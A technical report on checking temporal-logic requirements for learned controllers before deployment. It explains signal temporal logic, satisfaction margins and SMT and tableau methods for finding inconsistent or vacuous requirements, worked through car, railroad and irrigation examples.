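# Checking temporal requirements for consistency before a learned controller is deployed

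## Controllers, traces and temporal requirements

Requirements checking is the search for faults in a set of requirements rather than in the system that has to meet them. In control engineering, many requirements are temporal, which means they limit how quantities such as speed, distance or temperature may change over time, often with deadlines. Two such requirements can contradict each other. A requirement can also hold only because the situation it covers never arises, and a whole set can demand something that no controller could deliver or no real car could do. SMT solvers, programs that decide whether a logical formula with arithmetic has a solution, can find many of these faults before anyone builds a prototype. The checks apply to any control system, but they matter more when the controller is a neural network, because engineers cannot tell the intended behaviour from the network's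 parameters, and the written requirements may be the only precise statement of it.

Conflicts of this kind occur in ordinary rulebooks. Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, take an example from Singapore's official driving handbooks. One handbook advises drivers to leave a one-metre gap when passing a parked vehicle, and another forbids them to cross a solid double white line. If a car is badly parked in a lane with such a line, an autonomous car behind it cannot pass and obey both rules unless the lane is wide enough for both cars and the gap. A human driver would presumably cross the line, but for a program, someone has to decide beforehand what it should do.

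### Controllers, plants and hybrid systems

A controller reads measurements and sends commands to a physical process, which engineers call the plant. In a car with cruise control, the plant is the car, the measurement is its speed, and the command sets the throttle. Traditionally, an engineer writes the control law by hand. A common example is the PID controller, which computes its command from the current error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. In a learned controller, training sets the parameters of the control function, which is usually a neural network. Other parts of the system can also be learned. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe the typical autonomous vehicle as a chain in which perception software locates the car and the objects around it, planning software chooses a path, and control software issues steering, throttle and brake commands. A "learned component"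 is a trained part anywhere in that chain.

Most such machines are hybrid systems: their state changes continuously and also switches between discrete modes. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe a car in which this mixture caused trouble. Its steering controller limited the steering rate at low speed to protect the mechanism, and its safety system braked hard when the car strayed from the planned path and came too close to an obstacle. Each function was simple, but they interacted badly in a tight turn beside a concrete barrier. The steering limit kept the car from following its path, the safety system slowed it down, and the lower speed tightened the steering limit further. The car could end up stuttering in the middle of an intersection. The cause was an unlucky choice of parameters for the geometry of the planned paths; the analysis found no inherent flaw in the software design.

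A trace is an observer's record of the values of all signals over time. With one-second steps, it is a table with a row for each second and a column for each signal. A temporal requirement divides the possible traces into acceptable and unacceptable ones. It does not specify how the controller works inside, so the same requirement can apply to a PID loop and to the network that replaces it.

### Signal temporal logic

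Signal temporal logic (STL) is a language for such requirements. Oded Maler and Dejan Ničković introduced it in 2004, and engineers have since used it widely for the timing properties of hybrid systems. Its smallest formulas compare a signal, or a function of several signals, with a constant: v > 10, say. Larger formulas come from "not", "or" and one temporal operator, until, with a time interval attached:

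φ ::= f(x) > c, or ¬φ, or φ ∨ ψ, or φ U[a,b] ψ

The formula φ U[a,b] ψ holds at time t if ψ holds at some moment between t + a and t + b, and φ holds at every moment from t up to that moment. So "(v ≤ 10) U[0,30] (d ≥ 40)" means the car keeps its speed at 10 or less until the gap ahead is at least 40, which must happen within 30 seconds.

The other operators are abbreviations. "Eventually", F[a,b] φ, is "true until φ", which means that φ holds at least once in the interval. "Always", G[a,b] φ, is "not eventually not φ", which means that φ holds throughout the interval. "And" is defined from "or" and "not" in the usual way. The implication φ → ψ means "not φ, or ψ", so it holds whenever φ is false.

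Engineers often use patterns that nest these operators. In *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits*, Maler and Ničković give the example of a circuit whose signal x must always stay below 6 in absolute value. After each trigger, |x| must also drop below 1 within 600 time units and remain there for at least 300. The settling part is written F[0,600] G[0,300] (|x| < 1). Reversing the operators, to G[0,300] F[0,600] (|x| < 1), would let the signal keep leaving the band as long as it kept coming back.

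Definitions of the until operator differ on whether φ must hold at the starting moment and at the moment when ψ holds. Maler and Ničković require it at neither, while Melani, Bartocci and Chiari (2025), in *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic*, require it at both. The difference does not affect formulas that use only G and F, but a formula with U can change meaning when moved from one tool to another, so it helps to check each tool's definition.

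### A running example

Consider a car with a learned controller that sets its acceleration once a second. The controller receives two inputs: the gap d to the vehicle ahead, in metres, and a signal m that is true while a minimum-speed sign applies. The car's speed v, in metres per second, follows the rule

next v = v + u, with u between −8 and 3,

where u is the controller's command. Two requirements apply:

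- R1: G[0,60](d ≤ 20 → F[0,2](v ≤ 10))
- R2: G[0,60](m → G[0,5](v ≥ 15))

R1 means that whenever the gap is 20 metres or less in the first minute, the speed must be 10 or below at that step or at one of the next two. The car may speed up again straight after one such step. R2 means that whenever the minimum-speed sign applies, the speed must be at least 15 at that step and at each of the next five. A real gap depends partly on the car's own speed, but this example treats the gap d, like m, as an input determined by the surroundings, a simplification that matters later.

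The trace length needed to decide a formula depends only on the formula's time bounds. *Diagnosis and Repair for Synthesis from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2016) defines a formula's bound as the largest sum of nested upper time limits. This is 60 + 2 = 62 for R1 and 60 + 5 = 65 for R2, so a trace with steps 0 to 65 decides both.

One-second steps also leave out whatever happens between them. Melani and colleagues defend discrete time by arguing that digital hardware samples its signals anyway. That argument works for the controller but less well for the plant, which keeps moving between samples. Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, derive conditions under which a verdict on the samples also holds for the continuous signal. Roughly, the signal must be unable to move further between two samples than the margin by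 which the samples satisfy the formula.

### The satisfaction margin

That distance is the other thing STL offers besides a yes or a no. Fainekos and Pappas compare two signals under the rule that any drop below −10 must lead to a rise above 10 within two time units. Both signals obey it, but one of them barely does, and a little noise makes it fail. They therefore define a degree of satisfaction: the size of the perturbation that a signal can tolerate before the verdict changes. They also prove that a simple recursive calculation never overstates this degree. The result of the calculation is the satisfaction margin, written ρ. For discrete steps, *Logic-based Resilience Computation of Power Systems Against Frequency Requirements* (2025) gives rules equivalent to these:

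| Formula | Satisfaction margin at step t |
|---|---|
| f(x) > c | f(x) at step t, minus c |
| not φ | −ρ(φ, t) |
| φ and ψ | the smaller of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t) |
| φ or ψ | the larger of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t) |
| φ → ψ | the larger of −ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t) |
| G[a,b] φ | the smallest ρ(φ, t + i), for i from a to b |
| F[a,b] φ | the largest ρ(φ, t + i), for i from a to b |
| φ U[a,b] ψ | the largest value, for i from a to b, of the minimum of ρ(ψ, t + i) and all ρ(φ, t + j) with j < i |

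A formula holds if its margin is positive and fails if its margin is negative. If the margin is zero, the formula may hold or fail. For example, a speed of exactly 10 gives margin 0 for both v ≤ 10 and v < 10, but satisfies only the first.

The simplest case is a single limit. *RTAMT* (Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković, 2025), a paper on a software library for monitoring STL, shows two responses of a PID controller whose output must never exceed 1.1. One response peaks just under the limit and has a margin of +0.048. The other exceeds it and has a margin of −0.198.

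To calculate the margin for R1, suppose the gap is 50 metres except at step 4, when another car cuts in and reduces it to 18 metres for one second. The speed is 16 at step 4, 12 at step 5 and 9 at step 6. At step 4, the left side, d ≤ 20, has margin 20 − 18 = 2. The margin of the right side is the largest of 10 − 16, 10 − 12 and 10 − 9, which is 1. The margin of the implication is the larger of −2 and 1, which is also 1. At every other step, the wide gap gives the implication a margin of at least 30. G takes the smallest value over all steps, so R1 holds with margin 1 and would still hold if every signal were off by less than 1.

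If the car brakes more gently, to 14 and then 13, the right side drops to −3, and the implication takes the larger of −2 and −3. R1 fails with margin −2, which comes from the gap rather than the speed, because the smallest change that would repair the trace is a gap two metres wider. But the controller cannot set the gap. Yamaguchi and colleagues address this by supporting a version of STL that labels each variable as an input or an output. With the inputs held fixed, the margin is −3, the amount by which the car was too fast.

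The margin can also understate how safe a trace is, but it never overstates it. For example, "v ≤ 10 or v ≥ 10" is true at every speed, so no perturbation can make it false, but at v = 13 the rules give a margin of only 3.

Papers on STL call the margin "robustness". Neural network researchers use the same word to mean that a network's output changes little when its input changes slightly. *Investigating Robustness in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023) uses "robustness" for a third notion, so it calls the margin the "STL satisfaction value". This report calls the margin the "satisfaction margin" and the network property "perturbation robustness".

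### What an SMT solver takes in and returns

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver takes a list of variables and constraints on them. The constraints may combine "and", "or" and "not" with arithmetic comparisons. To encode a question about traces, a tool creates one variable for each signal at each step and unrolls the temporal operators. Melani and colleagues show this on G[2,3](F[0,1](a ≥ 80)), which becomes "(a₂ ≥ 80 or a₃ ≥ 80) and (a₃ ≥ 80 or a₄ ≥ 80)". R1 unrolls in the same way into 61 constraints, one for each step t from 0 to 60. Each requires that d exceeds 20 at t or that v is at most 10 at t, t + 1 or t + 2. The solver then returns one of three answers. "Sat" comes with a value for every variable, which here gives a complete example trace. "Unsat" means that no values satisfy the constraints, which no amount of simulation could establish. According to *SMT Solver Outputs*,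 a documentation page for the widely used solver cvc5, "unsat" can come with an unsatisfiable core, a subset of the constraints that already conflicts, though the solver does not guarantee that the core is minimal. "Unknown" means that the solver hit a time or memory limit, or that its methods do not cover the problem.

An SMT solver combines a SAT solver, which handles pure logic, with an arithmetic solver. The survey article *Satisfiability Modulo Theories* explains the method with a small formula: a is not at least 3, and a is at least 3 or at least 5. The method first replaces each comparison with a true-or-false variable, p₁ for "a ≥ 3" and p₂ for "a ≥ 5". The SAT solver then finds an assignment that satisfies the formula, with p₁ false and p₂ true. The arithmetic solver rules this out, since no number is both below 3 and at least 5, and adds the constraint "p₁ or not p₂". No assignment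 satisfies the formula and the new constraint together, so the result is "unsat". With hundreds of variables the process takes many rounds, but it always ends, because a finite set of comparisons can yield only finitely many such constraints.

### Five uses of one formula

Engineers usually use a requirement for a learned controller more than once. During training, the objective can include the satisfaction margin, so that the learning algorithm adjusts the network to increase that margin. During testing, the formula is the oracle, the rule that decides whether a simulated run passed. During formal verification, a verifier either establishes that every execution of the system model satisfies the formula or returns a trace that does not.

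After deployment, the formula becomes a runtime monitor. Its future operators are awkward to monitor because, when the gap closes, the speed two seconds later is still unknown. Yamaguchi and colleagues solve this by waiting for the formula's time bound to elapse and rewriting the formula to refer to the past. The inner part of R1 becomes "if the gap was 20 or less two steps ago, the speed has been 10 or less at some step since". The formula can also define a safety shield, a program between controller and plant that overrides a command when carrying it out would risk a violation. A shield also needs a model of the surroundings, and it protects only as far as that model is accurate.

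All five stages use the same formula, so a fault in it affects all of them. If the requirement set contradicts itself, no behaviour can reach the target score in training, every sufficiently long test fails, and the verifier finds a counterexample for every controller. *Specification*, Rozier's invited paper on formal methods for autonomous systems, points out that engineers may then keep changing the system model to no effect, because the error is not in the model. The monitor raises an alarm whatever the car does, and the shield runs out of commands it can allow. A requirement that holds vacuously is harder to notice because it passes at all five stages, and the agreement among them looks like independent confirmation although it rests on a single formula.

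For this reason, Rozier recommends that engineers debug the specification before using it in design, testing and operation. She reports that in one study of an automated air traffic control system, writing the models and requirements took over 100 person-hours, while the automated checking took less than 10 hours of computing. She also cites estimates that 70% of faults enter a system in the early design phases, but 96.5% are found only during integration and testing or later, when removing one can cost 300 to 1,000 times as much. These figures are for engineered systems in general, not neural networks specifically.

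Rozier lists satisfiability, vacuity and realizability among the established checks on a specification. Deadlines and a physical plant also raise the questions of whether a trace that has not yet violated any requirement can reach a point where every continuation will violate one, and whether the machine can do what the formulas require.

| Property of the requirement set | Question |
|---|---|
| Consistent | Does at least one trace satisfy every requirement? |
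| Non-vacuous | Does every part of each requirement matter, including its trigger? |
| Real-time consistent | Can every finite trace that has violated nothing so far continue without a violation? |
| Realizable | Can some controller satisfy the requirements whatever the allowed inputs turn out to be? |
| Physically feasible | Can the plant meet the requirements, given its dynamics and actuator limits? |

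## Consistency: does any behaviour satisfy all the requirements?

Requirements φ₁ to φₙ are consistent if their conjunction, φ₁ ∧ φ₂ ∧ … ∧ φₙ, is satisfiable, so engineers can check consistency with a single solver query. If the solver returns "unsat", no controller, learned or hand-written, can satisfy all the requirements.

Checking requirements in pairs can miss conflicts among three or more. Suppose a car must brake or steer within two seconds, must not brake during that time, and must not steer during that time. It can satisfy any two of these rules, but not all three.

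The same kind of query also finds redundant requirements. Zamponi, Lammel and colleagues (2026) note in *STLSat* that a requirement is redundant exactly when its negation and the other requirements cannot all be satisfied together. For example, a speed limit of 120 is redundant beside a limit of 100, because no speed is both below 100 and at least 120. Dokhanchi and colleagues had earlier built a debugging framework for temporal formulas that includes this check.

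Consistency is a weak property because the solver chooses the inputs as well as the controller's outputs. R1 and R2 from the running example are consistent because both hold at any speed if the gap stays at 50 metres and no minimum-speed sign ever applies. The query also contains no model of the car, so the example trace may include a jump from 5 to 30 metres per second within one second. An "unsat" result is therefore more informative than "sat". It means that no controller can satisfy the requirements with any plant, whereas "sat" means only that at least one behaviour satisfies them.

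### From temporal operators to arithmetic

To build the query, a tool unrolls the temporal operators from the outside in, by fixed rules. Write φ@t for the constraint that φ holds at step t:

| Formula at step t | Constraint |
|---|---|
| f(x) > c | f(x) > c, using the variables for step t |
| not φ, φ and ψ, φ or ψ | the same connective, applied to φ@t and ψ@t |
| G[a,b] φ | φ@(t+a) and φ@(t+a+1) and … and φ@(t+b) |
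| F[a,b] φ | φ@(t+a) or φ@(t+a+1) or … or φ@(t+b) |
| φ U[a,b] ψ | for some i from a to b: ψ@(t+i), and φ at every step from t to t+i−1 |

The earlier example G[2,3](F[0,1](a ≥ 80)) expands to (a₂ ≥ 80 or a₃ ≥ 80) and (a₃ ≥ 80 or a₄ ≥ 80). The outer G becomes the "and", and the inner F becomes the "or" in each half. If a₃ is at least 80, both halves are satisfied, and the solver can set a₂ and a₄ to any value.

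The drawback of this encoding is its size. At one-second steps, R1's 61 constraints contain four comparisons each, or 244 in total. If engineers sample ten times as often, the outer interval covers 601 steps and the inner one 21. The total rises to 13,222, about 54 times as many, because finer sampling adds steps to both intervals. Each further level of nesting can multiply the total again, though a tool can save some of the work by reusing repeated parts.

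A first-order encoding avoids the unrolling by treating a signal as a function from step numbers to values and keeping the quantifiers "for every" and "for some" in the formula. R1 becomes "for every t from 0 to 60, d(t) > 20 or, for some i from 0 to 2, v(t+i) ≤ 10". The formula hardly gets longer when 60 becomes 60,000, but the solver now has to handle the quantifiers, and on some formulas it finds no answer in reasonable time. Li, Vardi and Rozier developed an encoding of this type for mission-time linear temporal logic (MLTL), a relative of STL whose signals are only true or false. Zamponi and colleagues extended it to real-valued signals.

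### A conflict between two railroad requirements

Melani and colleagues use two requirements for a railroad system, in which a is an angle, to show how easily a reader can miss a conflict:

- G[3,50](F[5,20](a ≥ 80))
- G[10,60](a ≥ 80 → G[20,40](a < 60))

The first requirement is that, for each step from 3 to 50, the angle must reach 80 at least once between 5 and 20 steps later. The second is that, if the angle is 80 or more at any step from 10 to 60, it must stay below 60 from 20 to 40 steps after that step.

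Melani and colleagues prove the conflict by rewriting the formulas through a series of equivalences. There is also a shorter proof:

1. Apply the first requirement at step 5. The angle must be at least 80 at some step s between 10 and 25.
2. Since s lies between 10 and 60, the second requirement applies there, so the angle is below 60 at every step from s + 20 to s + 40.
3. Apply the first requirement again, at step s + 15. This step lies between 25 and 40, so the requirement is still in force, and the angle must reach 80 somewhere between s + 20 and s + 35.
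4. All of these steps fall in the period in which the angle must stay below 60.

The second requirement enforces a pause of 21 steps, but the first allows at most 15 steps in a row without a high value, so they conflict. Reviewers can look by hand for this pattern, in which one rule requires something to keep happening and another requires a pause after each occurrence. The proof does not depend on time moving in steps, so the conflict also holds in continuous time.

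Unrolling the pair produces 99 constraints containing 1,890 comparisons in total. That is far too many for a person to check one by one, but a small problem for a solver. With the SMT encoding of Zamponi and colleagues, a solver took about 0.02 seconds to find the full set of four railroad requirements inconsistent.

### Following the obligations through time

Many steps in an unrolled formula repeat the step before. If x must stay above 5 for a thousand steps, the encoding contains the same comparison a thousand times. Melani and colleagues therefore proposed a tree-shaped tableau instead. Each node holds a step number and the set of obligations still to be met. The algorithm splits obligations into simpler ones, branches wherever there is a choice, and moves to the next step when nothing remains to be done at the current one.

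The paper's example combines G[0,10](x > 5) with F[0,11](x < 0). At step 0, the G operator adds the constraint x > 5, and the F operator creates two branches, one where x < 0 holds now and one where it holds later. An arithmetic solver rejects the first branch because x can't be both above 5 and below 0. The second branch carries the F obligation forward. Nothing changes until step 10, so the algorithm skips to that step, where the same conflict rules out x < 0 again. At step 11 the G obligation has expired and no longer conflicts with x < 0, so the algorithm accepts the branch. This branch also gives an example trace in which x is 6 up to step 10 and −1 at step 11. If the algorithm had rejected every branch, the requirements would be inconsistent.

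Nested operators make this harder. In G[0,10](F[0,1] p), every step creates a new obligation with its own deadline, and the tree can grow exponentially. The algorithm can stop at the first accepted branch if the set is consistent, but otherwise it must close every branch. Melani and colleagues reduced this work in part by storing rejected nodes, so that the algorithm does not explore an equivalent node again. Their program checked the railroad set in 0.24 seconds with this memory, but hit the 120-second time limit without it.

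### An error in the time jumps

Melani and colleagues published proofs that the tableau with jumps is sound and complete, meaning that it accepts only satisfiable formulas and accepts all of them. In 2026, two of them joined Zamponi and colleagues in reporting that the jump rule is faulty. Their counterexample is

G[0,5](p or G[2,2] p) and G[3,5] q,

where p stands for x ≥ 0 and q for x < 0. At step 3, q rules out p, so the first part can hold only if p is true two steps later, at step 5. But q must also be true at step 5, so the formula is unsatisfiable. The 2025 program jumped from step 3 to step 5 and moved the obligation along by the length of the jump, from step 5 to step 7. By then q had expired, and the program reported "sat" with a trace that violates the formula.

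The old rule could also cause the opposite error, making the program call a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. Zamponi and colleagues give an example in which one obligation can be met only at step 8 or 9, but the rule skipped both and jumped to step 10.

The basic tableau, which moves one step at a time, is still correct. Zamponi and colleagues introduced a stricter rule for the jumps. It calculates the earliest and latest steps at which each comparison can appear, and allows a jump only across steps where comparisons that might clash cannot appear together. They proved the new rule correct by hand and formalised the proofs in Lean 4, a program that checks proofs mechanically, with help from the language model GPT-5.6 Sol.

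Such errors are easier to catch when the solver answers "sat". A few lines of code can then evaluate every requirement on the returned trace, which would have exposed the first error at once. An "unsat" answer comes with no trace to test, so a reasonable safeguard is to run a second solver that uses a different method.

### Timings

*STLSat* is also the name of a program that contains three methods: the corrected tableau, an unrolled SMT encoding and a first-order encoding. Zamponi and colleagues ran all three, and the 2025 tableau, on the nine requirement sets that Melani and colleagues had collected, plus an irrigation example of their own. Four small sets, for a car, a thermostat, a water tank and a battery, are consistent, and every method settled each of them in under 0.6 seconds. The rest took the following times in seconds, with a limit of 120:

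| Requirement set | Requirements | Steps | Consistent? | SMT | First-order | Corrected tableau | 2025 tableau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railroad | 4 | 100 | no | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 5.41 |
| Irrigation | 3 | 160 | no | 0.03 | over limit | 0.04 | 0.68 |
| Powertrain | 9 | 1,250 | yes | 1.07 | 0.02 | 25.03 | 2.30 |
| Transmission and fuel control | 10 | 2,020 | no | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 1.46 |
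| Satellite attitude control | 37 | 13,799 | no | over limit | 0.02 | over limit | 3.12 |
| Aerospace software | 31 | 1,010 | yes | 37.58 | over limit | over limit | 8.78 |

None of the three correct methods finished every set. Unrolling failed on the satellite set, which has by far the longest horizon. The first-order encoding settled the satellite set almost instantly but ran out of time on three irrigation formulas, so the size of a requirement set poorly predicts this method's running time. The 2025 tableau finished every set with the right verdicts, but its user could not have known they were right.

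In Melani and colleagues' experiments, the tableau beat an SMT encoding on every set except the railroad. On the powertrain set, the tableau took 1.2 seconds and the SMT encoding 19.1. The newer SMT encoding needs about one second for the same set. The machines differ, but much of the tableau's lead probably came from how Melani and colleagues had programmed the SMT encoding. When they switched off jumping in the tableau, the powertrain time rose from 1.2 to 93 seconds. With the corrected rule, jumping no longer helps on this set, which takes 25.0 seconds with it and 22.2 without.

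Three of the nine collected sets are inconsistent: railroad, transmission and satellite. Melani and colleagues take this as a sign that the check is useful. They may be right, but they adapted these sets from published papers, and the adaptation could have introduced some of the conflicts. The aerospace set, which came directly from an industrial partner and describes a real system, is consistent.

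Zamponi and colleagues also tested 63 MLTL formulas from NASA and Boeing avionics projects, with a median horizon of 100,000 steps. Their first-order encoding solved 62 of them within 80 seconds and could not parse the last. The earlier encoding by Li, Vardi and Rozier solved 46. All 63 formulas are satisfiable, so this test measures how quickly a method confirms that requirements are consistent, not how well it finds a conflict. On about 12,000 randomly generated formulas the order reversed, and the tableau was usually the fastest of the three methods. Random formulas contain many nested operators with wide intervals, which suit the tableau's jumps, while the avionics formulas use only G and F. It therefore makes sense to run all three methods in parallel and take the first answer, as the *STLSat* program can.

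### Locating the conflict

"Unsat" for a set of 37 requirements is not much help until someone knows which of them conflict. An unsatisfiable core narrows the search. The irrigation example shows how. A controller sets a water flow f, in litres per minute, under three requirements:

- W1: G[0,100](F[10,40](f ≥ 50))
- W2: G[0,120](f ≥ 50 → F[0,10](G[0,30](f < 5)))
- W3: G[0,120](f < 100)

W1 keeps the crops watered by requiring a watering in every window of 31 steps. W2 requires a dry spell of 31 consecutive steps that begins within ten steps after each watering, and W3 prevents flooding. The tableau in *STLSat* returns W1 and W2 as the core, so the conflict does not involve the flood limit. W1 and W2 conflict because the dry spell fills an entire window in which W1 requires a watering.

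The core identifies the conflicting requirements but not how to fix them. Here, changing the 30 in W2 to 29 is enough, because repeating one step of watering followed by 30 dry steps then satisfies all three requirements. The agronomists would need to decide whether the crops can manage with a slightly shorter dry spell, and they might prefer to relax W1 instead.

To extract a core, the program records which comparisons clash each time it rejects a branch. It traces each comparison back to its requirement and collects the requirements from all rejected branches. The result always contains a real conflict, but it may also contain requirements that were involved in a rejected branch but aren't needed for the contradiction. Zamponi and colleagues do not claim that their cores are minimal.

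The deletion algorithm, described by Narizzano, Pulina and colleagues in *Property Specification Patterns at Work*, removes requirements that aren't needed to produce the conflict. It takes each requirement in turn and checks the set without it. If the remaining set is still inconsistent, the algorithm drops the requirement for good; otherwise it keeps it. On the irrigation set, it keeps W1 because W2 and W3 are consistent together, keeps W2 because W1 and W3 are consistent together, and drops W3 because W1 and W2 still conflict. This takes one solver call per requirement, and the result is minimal, meaning that removing any member ends the conflict. If engineers replace the consistency check with a realizability check, the same loop finds an unrealizable core.

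An inconsistent set of requirements can have several minimal cores, and these can differ in size. If the conflicts are separate, repairing one leaves the others in place. Finding every core among 37 requirements by brute force would mean checking all 2³⁷ subsets, about 137 billion. Algorithms avoid most of these checks because every superset of an inconsistent set is inconsistent and every subset of a consistent set is consistent. For everyday work, Narizzano and colleagues prefer to find one core quickly. Engineers can then repair it and run the check again.

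### Requirements written from patterns

All of this requires formulas, but few engineers write temporal logic fluently. They can instead use specification patterns, which are sentence templates, such as "whenever P holds, S eventually holds", that each have a fixed translation into logic. The engineer fills in P and S and chooses a scope, such as "globally" or "after Q", and a program produces the formula.

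Narizzano and colleagues needed to express numeric limits for the controller of a robot arm, such as "the angle of joint 1 stays below 170 degrees". The standard patterns accept only true-or-false statements, so the team added comparisons between a signal and a constant. If the requirements compare a signal with only a few constants, those constants divide its values into a few ranges, and true-or-false variables can represent which range the signal is in. The requirements then become formulas of linear temporal logic (LTL), for which fast solvers already exist. More general arithmetic can make the consistency problem undecidable, which means that no algorithm answers it correctly in every case.

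This approach scales well. The team's tool checked up to 1,920 artificially generated requirements, with 160 variables and up to eight constants, in under 500 seconds of processor time. It checked the 75 requirements for the robot arm within seconds. The largest generated set had about fifty times as many requirements as the satellite set, but the comparison favours the patterns because much of the cost of checking STL comes from its time bounds. LTL has no deadlines, so "eventually" sets no limit on how long something may take. For a car that has two seconds to slow down, an LTL check would miss many of the conflicts that matter.

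Filipovikj, Rodriguez-Navas and colleagues (2017), in *SMT-based Consistency Analysis of Industrial Systems Requirements*, keep the deadlines in the requirements. An engineer rewrites each requirement as a pattern sentence, and a tool turns it into timed computation tree logic, which can express deadlines and distinguish what happens in all possible futures from what happens in some. The team then translates the patterns into first-order formulas, encodes these in simplified form for the SMT solver Z3, and uses it to check whether they can all be satisfied together. Each requirement keeps the same identifier throughout, so engineers can match an unsatisfiable core to the original sentences.

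They applied the method to the fuel gauge in Scania's heavy vehicles. One requirement is that, whenever the parking brake is off, the gauge must not show more fuel than the tank contains. Five patterns covered all the requirements, and the simplest, "this always holds", covered 54% of them. This suggests that formalising requirements may not take a specialist.

The case is a limited test of whether the method finds faults, though. The more detailed levels of the design had no written requirements, so the researchers reconstructed them from behavioural models and production code. If a working product already behaves as its requirements describe, its behaviour is a trace that satisfies them. Conflicts are more likely in requirements that several people write before there is a working system.

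### Continuous time and longer horizons

Sampling can hide a conflict. Suppose that a car's speed is 10, must reach 15 one second later, and must never lie strictly between the two. A trace with one-second steps satisfies this with samples of 10 and 15, but a real car would pass through 12. Sampling can also create a conflict. If a signal must be above 15 at some point within the next second, below 10 at another and exactly 12 at a third, a trace with one-second steps has only two samples for three values. The solver returns "unsat", although finer steps would remove the problem.

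Some solvers handle continuous time. Bae and Lee developed an SMT encoding for continuous-time STL, and a later version also handles satisfiability. The related tool STLmc checks formulas against a model of the plant. Other work keeps exact times but replaces signals with events. *TEMPORA* (2025) presents a solver for metric temporal logic, another logic with deadlines, over sequences of events with real-valued time stamps. The solver translates a formula into an automaton with clocks and searches for a path on which the formula holds. The search took less than two milliseconds on one of the test formulas.

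Satisfiability for STL with bounded operators over continuous time is EXPSPACE-complete, so in the worst case any algorithm needs memory that grows exponentially with the length of the formula. Part of the reason is that a few digits can describe a very long time. Raising a bound from 1,000 to 1,000,000 makes the formula only three digits longer but extends the behaviour by 999,000 time units.

Melani and colleagues claim the same complexity for discrete time, but that is probably too high. They take their lower bound from metric temporal logic, which also allows operators without an upper time limit. If every operator has a limit, a satisfying trace needs at most exponentially many steps, so an algorithm could guess the trace and verify it in exponential time. Problems solvable this way form the class NEXPTIME, which most theorists believe to be smaller than EXPSPACE. Both bounds describe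 the worst formulas, so the timings above are a better guide to what engineers should expect.

Every bounded check also depends on the chosen horizon. In the irrigation example, shortening the outer interval of W1 from [0,100] to [0,39] to speed up the solver makes the requirements consistent, because the water can run from step 40 to step 49 and stay off from step 50 to step 80, and W1 ends just before it would require another watering. With [0,40], they conflict again. "Unsat" is the safer answer here too. A longer outer G interval only adds constraints, so a conflict over a short horizon remains over a longer one, but requirements that are consistent over the short horizon may conflict over the longer one. Melani and colleagues consider a finite horizon acceptable if it covers the real duration of use, such as the length of a flight.

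A controller that runs indefinitely has no such duration, so engineers need a logic that allows infinite traces. Some solvers can handle these, but *MightyPPL* (2026), which compares a new solver for metric temporal logic with *TEMPORA*, reports that infinite event sequences are harder than finite ones for both tools. *STLSat* does not yet support operators without a time limit.

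## Vacuity: requirements that hold for empty reasons

The trace that shows R1 and R2 to be consistent has a wide gap and no minimum-speed sign, so it triggers neither of them. Both are implications, so they hold whenever their "if" part is false. Beatty and Bryant described this problem in a 1994 paper on verifying a microprocessor and called it antecedent failure, meaning that a formula passes because its "if" part never becomes true.

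Beer and colleagues generalised the idea in 1997. They defined a system as satisfying a formula vacuously if it satisfies the formula and would still do so with some part of the formula replaced by anything at all. In *Vacuous Real-time Requirements*, Post, Hoenicke and Podelski (2011) quote Beer and colleagues' experience that about 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. Beer and colleagues say these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the environment.

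Nobody can try every possible replacement, but Kupferman and Vardi showed that one extreme replacement is enough. The method first rewrites the formula so that "not" applies only to single comparisons. R1 becomes

G[0,60](d > 20 or F[0,2](v ≤ 10)).

In this form, changing a comparison from false to true never makes the formula false, so a formula that holds with "false" in place of a comparison holds with anything there. R1 contains two comparisons, so it can be vacuous in two ways. Replacing v ≤ 10 with "false" leaves G[0,60](d > 20), which holds if the gap never closes to 20. This case is called antecedent failure. Replacing d > 20 with "false" leaves G[0,60](F[0,2](v ≤ 10)), which holds if the car keeps slowing to 10 whatever the gap. If the set also limits the speed to 10 throughout, R1 is vacuous in this second way, even if the gap closes many times.

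Beer and colleagues checked formulas against a finished design. Engineers who do not have one yet can check whether a formula is vacuous by itself, whether a requirement is vacuous within its set, or whether a single trace passes vacuously. The answers can differ. For example, R1 is not vacuous by itself, but it becomes vacuous in a set that also requires the gap to stay above 20. A test drive on an empty road passes R1 vacuously even if the set is sound.

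### Checking a formula before there is a system

*Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos, 2016) describes a program that checks a specification for validity, redundancy and vacuity, in that order. The program stops at the first fault because a fault can make later checks meaningless. For example, a vacuity result is not meaningful for a formula that no behaviour can satisfy.

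The validity check asks the solver whether the formula is satisfiable and whether its negation is. If the negation is unsatisfiable, the formula is a tautology, which every system satisfies. In an online survey, Dokhanchi and colleagues asked people who knew temporal logic to formalise a requirement about a car's speed v: it must rise above 100 at some moment in the first 30 seconds and then remain there for 20 seconds. One of them wrote

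F[0,30](v > 100 → G[0,20](v > 100)).

This formula is always true. If the speed is 100 or less at any moment in the first 30 seconds, the implication holds at that moment because its "if" part is false. Otherwise the speed is above 100 for the whole 30 seconds, including the first 20, so the implication holds at the start. The correct formula is F[0,30](G[0,20](v > 100)).

The redundancy check reports a conjunct that follows from the others, but that conjunct may be the correct one. To require that the speed exceed 100 at least once in every 10-second window starting in the first 40 seconds, one person wrote G[0,40](v > 100) and G[0,40](F[0,10](v > 100)). The program reported the second conjunct as redundant, but it is the right translation and the first is far too strong, so deleting the second would have left only the mistake.

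Two conjuncts can also each be redundant even though they can't both be removed. In "F[0,10](p and q), F[0,10] p and G[0,10] q", either of the first two conjuncts follows from the remaining two. If both are removed, p no longer has to occur.

The vacuity check replaces each comparison with "false" in turn and tests whether the whole specification implies the altered formula. The solver does this by searching for a trace that satisfies the specification but violates the altered formula. If it finds one, the comparison matters, and engineers can keep the trace as a test case. If it returns "unsat", no such trace exists, so the comparison never matters and the program returns the shorter, equivalent formula.

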